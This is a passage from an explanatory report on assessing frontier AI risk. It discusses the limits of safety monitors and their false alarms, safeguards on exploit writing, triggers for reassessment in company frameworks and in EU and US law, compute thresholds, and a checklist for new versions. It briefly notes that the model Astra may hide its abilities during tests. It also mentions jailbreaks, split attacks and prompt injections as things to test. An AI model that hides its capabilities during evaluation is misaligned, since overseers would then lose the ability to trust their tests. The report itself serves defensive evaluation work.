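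A monitor also has a limited usable context length and may miss a single line in a long record. Reading the history both in sections and as a whole reduces that risk. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company extended monitoring to outside customers' use of Astra with tools, which required significant computation. The system card lists one exception, an older developer interface.

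False alarms are the main practical difficulty. Suppose 60 of 100,000 sessions contain serious misbehaviour, and a monitor catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the other sessions. Staff then face about 1,000 false alarms and 54 real cases. Cheap tokens make a second, more careful reading affordable, and if it clears 95% of the false alarms, about 50 remain.

Running a model more times can help defenders even more than attackers. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and each run has an independent 5% chance of finding each one. With 10 runs, an attacker almost certainly finds at least one flaw, while a defender finds only about 8 of the 20. With 100 runs, a defender has an 89% chance of finding them all. But the defender must run the search first and repair the flaws in time. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports the objection that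 a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware crew can.

Defenders also need skills that safeguards block, such as writing proof-of-concept exploits to show which flaws need urgent repair. In tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for such exploits under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. The same weights therefore have at least two risk profiles, and admitting more users to the programme changes the overall risk even if the model doesn't change.

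### Deciding when to assess again

Early company frameworks tied fresh tests to growth in effective compute. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's 2024 policy set the mark at a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements, and Google DeepMind's first framework aimed for every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress. How often such a rule requires a test depends on the estimate of efficiency:

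| Trigger | Effective compute grows 15× a year | Effective compute grows 50× a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2× | every 3.1 months | every 2.1 months |
| 4× | every 6.1 months | every 4.3 months |
| 6× | every 7.9 months | every 5.5 months |

Later frameworks leave more to judgement. OpenAI's 2025 version covers updates that could plausibly reach a new risk threshold, including a distilled model with unexpectedly large gains or a significant change in how the company deploys an existing model. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version calls for another assessment when a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. In August 2026, OpenAI was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

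Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) notes that a developer might use one analysis for a broad category of models instead of writing a new one for each release. That saves effort but lets small changes accumulate. If a fourfold increase in effective compute triggers a new assessment, three successive 1.8-fold increases would each fall below the trigger but together raise effective compute 5.8-fold. Developers should therefore compare each new model with the last one that received a full assessment.

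Anthropic's policy also has a threshold that a price cut could help a model cross. One of its two conditions is that models could replace the company's whole research staff at no more than five times the human cost. If models could already do the work at 12 times the human cost, a 60% fall in cost per task would bring them to 4.8 times and over the threshold, even if they had gained no new skills.

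Legislators have borrowed from these frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for the laws in the European Union, California and New York. But those laws select models mainly by training computation:

- **The EU's AI Act** presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that line on other grounds. Its 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. Further training by the original developer counts as part of the same model.
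- **California's SB 53** covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning included. A developer must publish a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version, and large developers must explain how they decide what counts as one.
- **New York's RAISE Act**, as the legislature passed it in 2025, combined a line of 10²⁶ operations with a minimum training cost of $100 million. It also covered models distilled from such a model at a cost of more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

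A rule based only on training computation would miss changes that involve no training, such as giving an existing model better memory, more tools or a computing budget 20 times as large. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models handles this better, because it lists new tools and more computation at the time of use among the changes that can require an updated risk report.

### Keeping compute thresholds beside capability tests

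Efficiency gains steadily weaken a fixed compute threshold. If a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today and training efficiency improves threefold a year, another developer can match it with 10²⁵ operations after 2.1 years. This takes one year if efficiency improves tenfold a year, and 7 to 10 months at the 16- to 60-fold annual rates that MIRI estimated for catching up with an existing model. Distillation can be faster still, since a student model trained with 3% of its teacher's computation would need only 3 × 10²⁴ operations from the start.

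Meanwhile, the largest training runs keep growing, so a fixed threshold also covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. Regulators could lower the threshold as smaller models gain dangerous capabilities, but it would then cover many harmless models too. If they instead raised it to keep up with the frontier, they would miss smaller models with the same dangerous capabilities as last year's larger ones.

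There is still a good case for keeping the thresholds. A developer can estimate the computation before training starts, when no model exists to test. The figure is fairly easy to check, and using it spares most small developers the cost of a full assessment. New dangers have also tended to appear first in the largest models. Thresholds are also useful because a model can't change how much computation was used to train it, whereas Astra's results suggest that it may be able to hide its abilities in a test.

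A compute threshold works best as a trigger for testing. A model above the threshold should get a full assessment regardless of what its developer expects. A model below it should also get one if it matches an already assessed model on dangerous tasks, or if its developer distilled it from one. Open-weight models need particular attention because the White House's voluntary reviews don't yet cover them, according to The Next Web.

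### A checklist for a new version

1. **Baseline.** Compare the new version with the last one that had a full assessment. List every change since then in weights, window, scaffold, tools, memory, price and access.
2. **Long harmful tasks.** Run complete tasks at the largest budget that a serious attacker could pay for. Test the stages separately to tell skill from stamina.
3. **Cost.** Calculate the cost per success at current list prices, including failed attempts and the work of getting around the safeguards.
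4. **Repeated attempts.** Measure success within 1, 4 and 16 attempts on the same target. Don't calculate it from the average success rate.
5. **Jailbreaks.** Plot the safeguards' failures against the attacker's attempts, and include attacks that are new to the developer.
6. **Long sessions.** Test refusals, prompt injections and rule-following late in a session and after compaction.
7. **Split attacks.** Check whether monitoring can connect requests across sessions and accounts.
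8. **Oversight.** Measure what monitors catch from reasoning alone, from actions alone and from both, at the effort setting that customers use.
9. **Test awareness.** Count how often the model suspects a test, and repeat the main results without those runs.
10. **Cause.** Credit a change to length or efficiency only if a test varied that factor and held the rest constant.
11. **Copies.** Estimate when an open-weight model will have the same ability, and what defenders can repair before then.
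12. **Verdict.** Record each risk as higher, lower or unchanged, with its evidence. Don't let an improvement in one cancel a deterioration in another.
13. **Next assessment.** Set triggers for capability, cost per success, usable length, token budget and access as well as training computation, and add a latest date.
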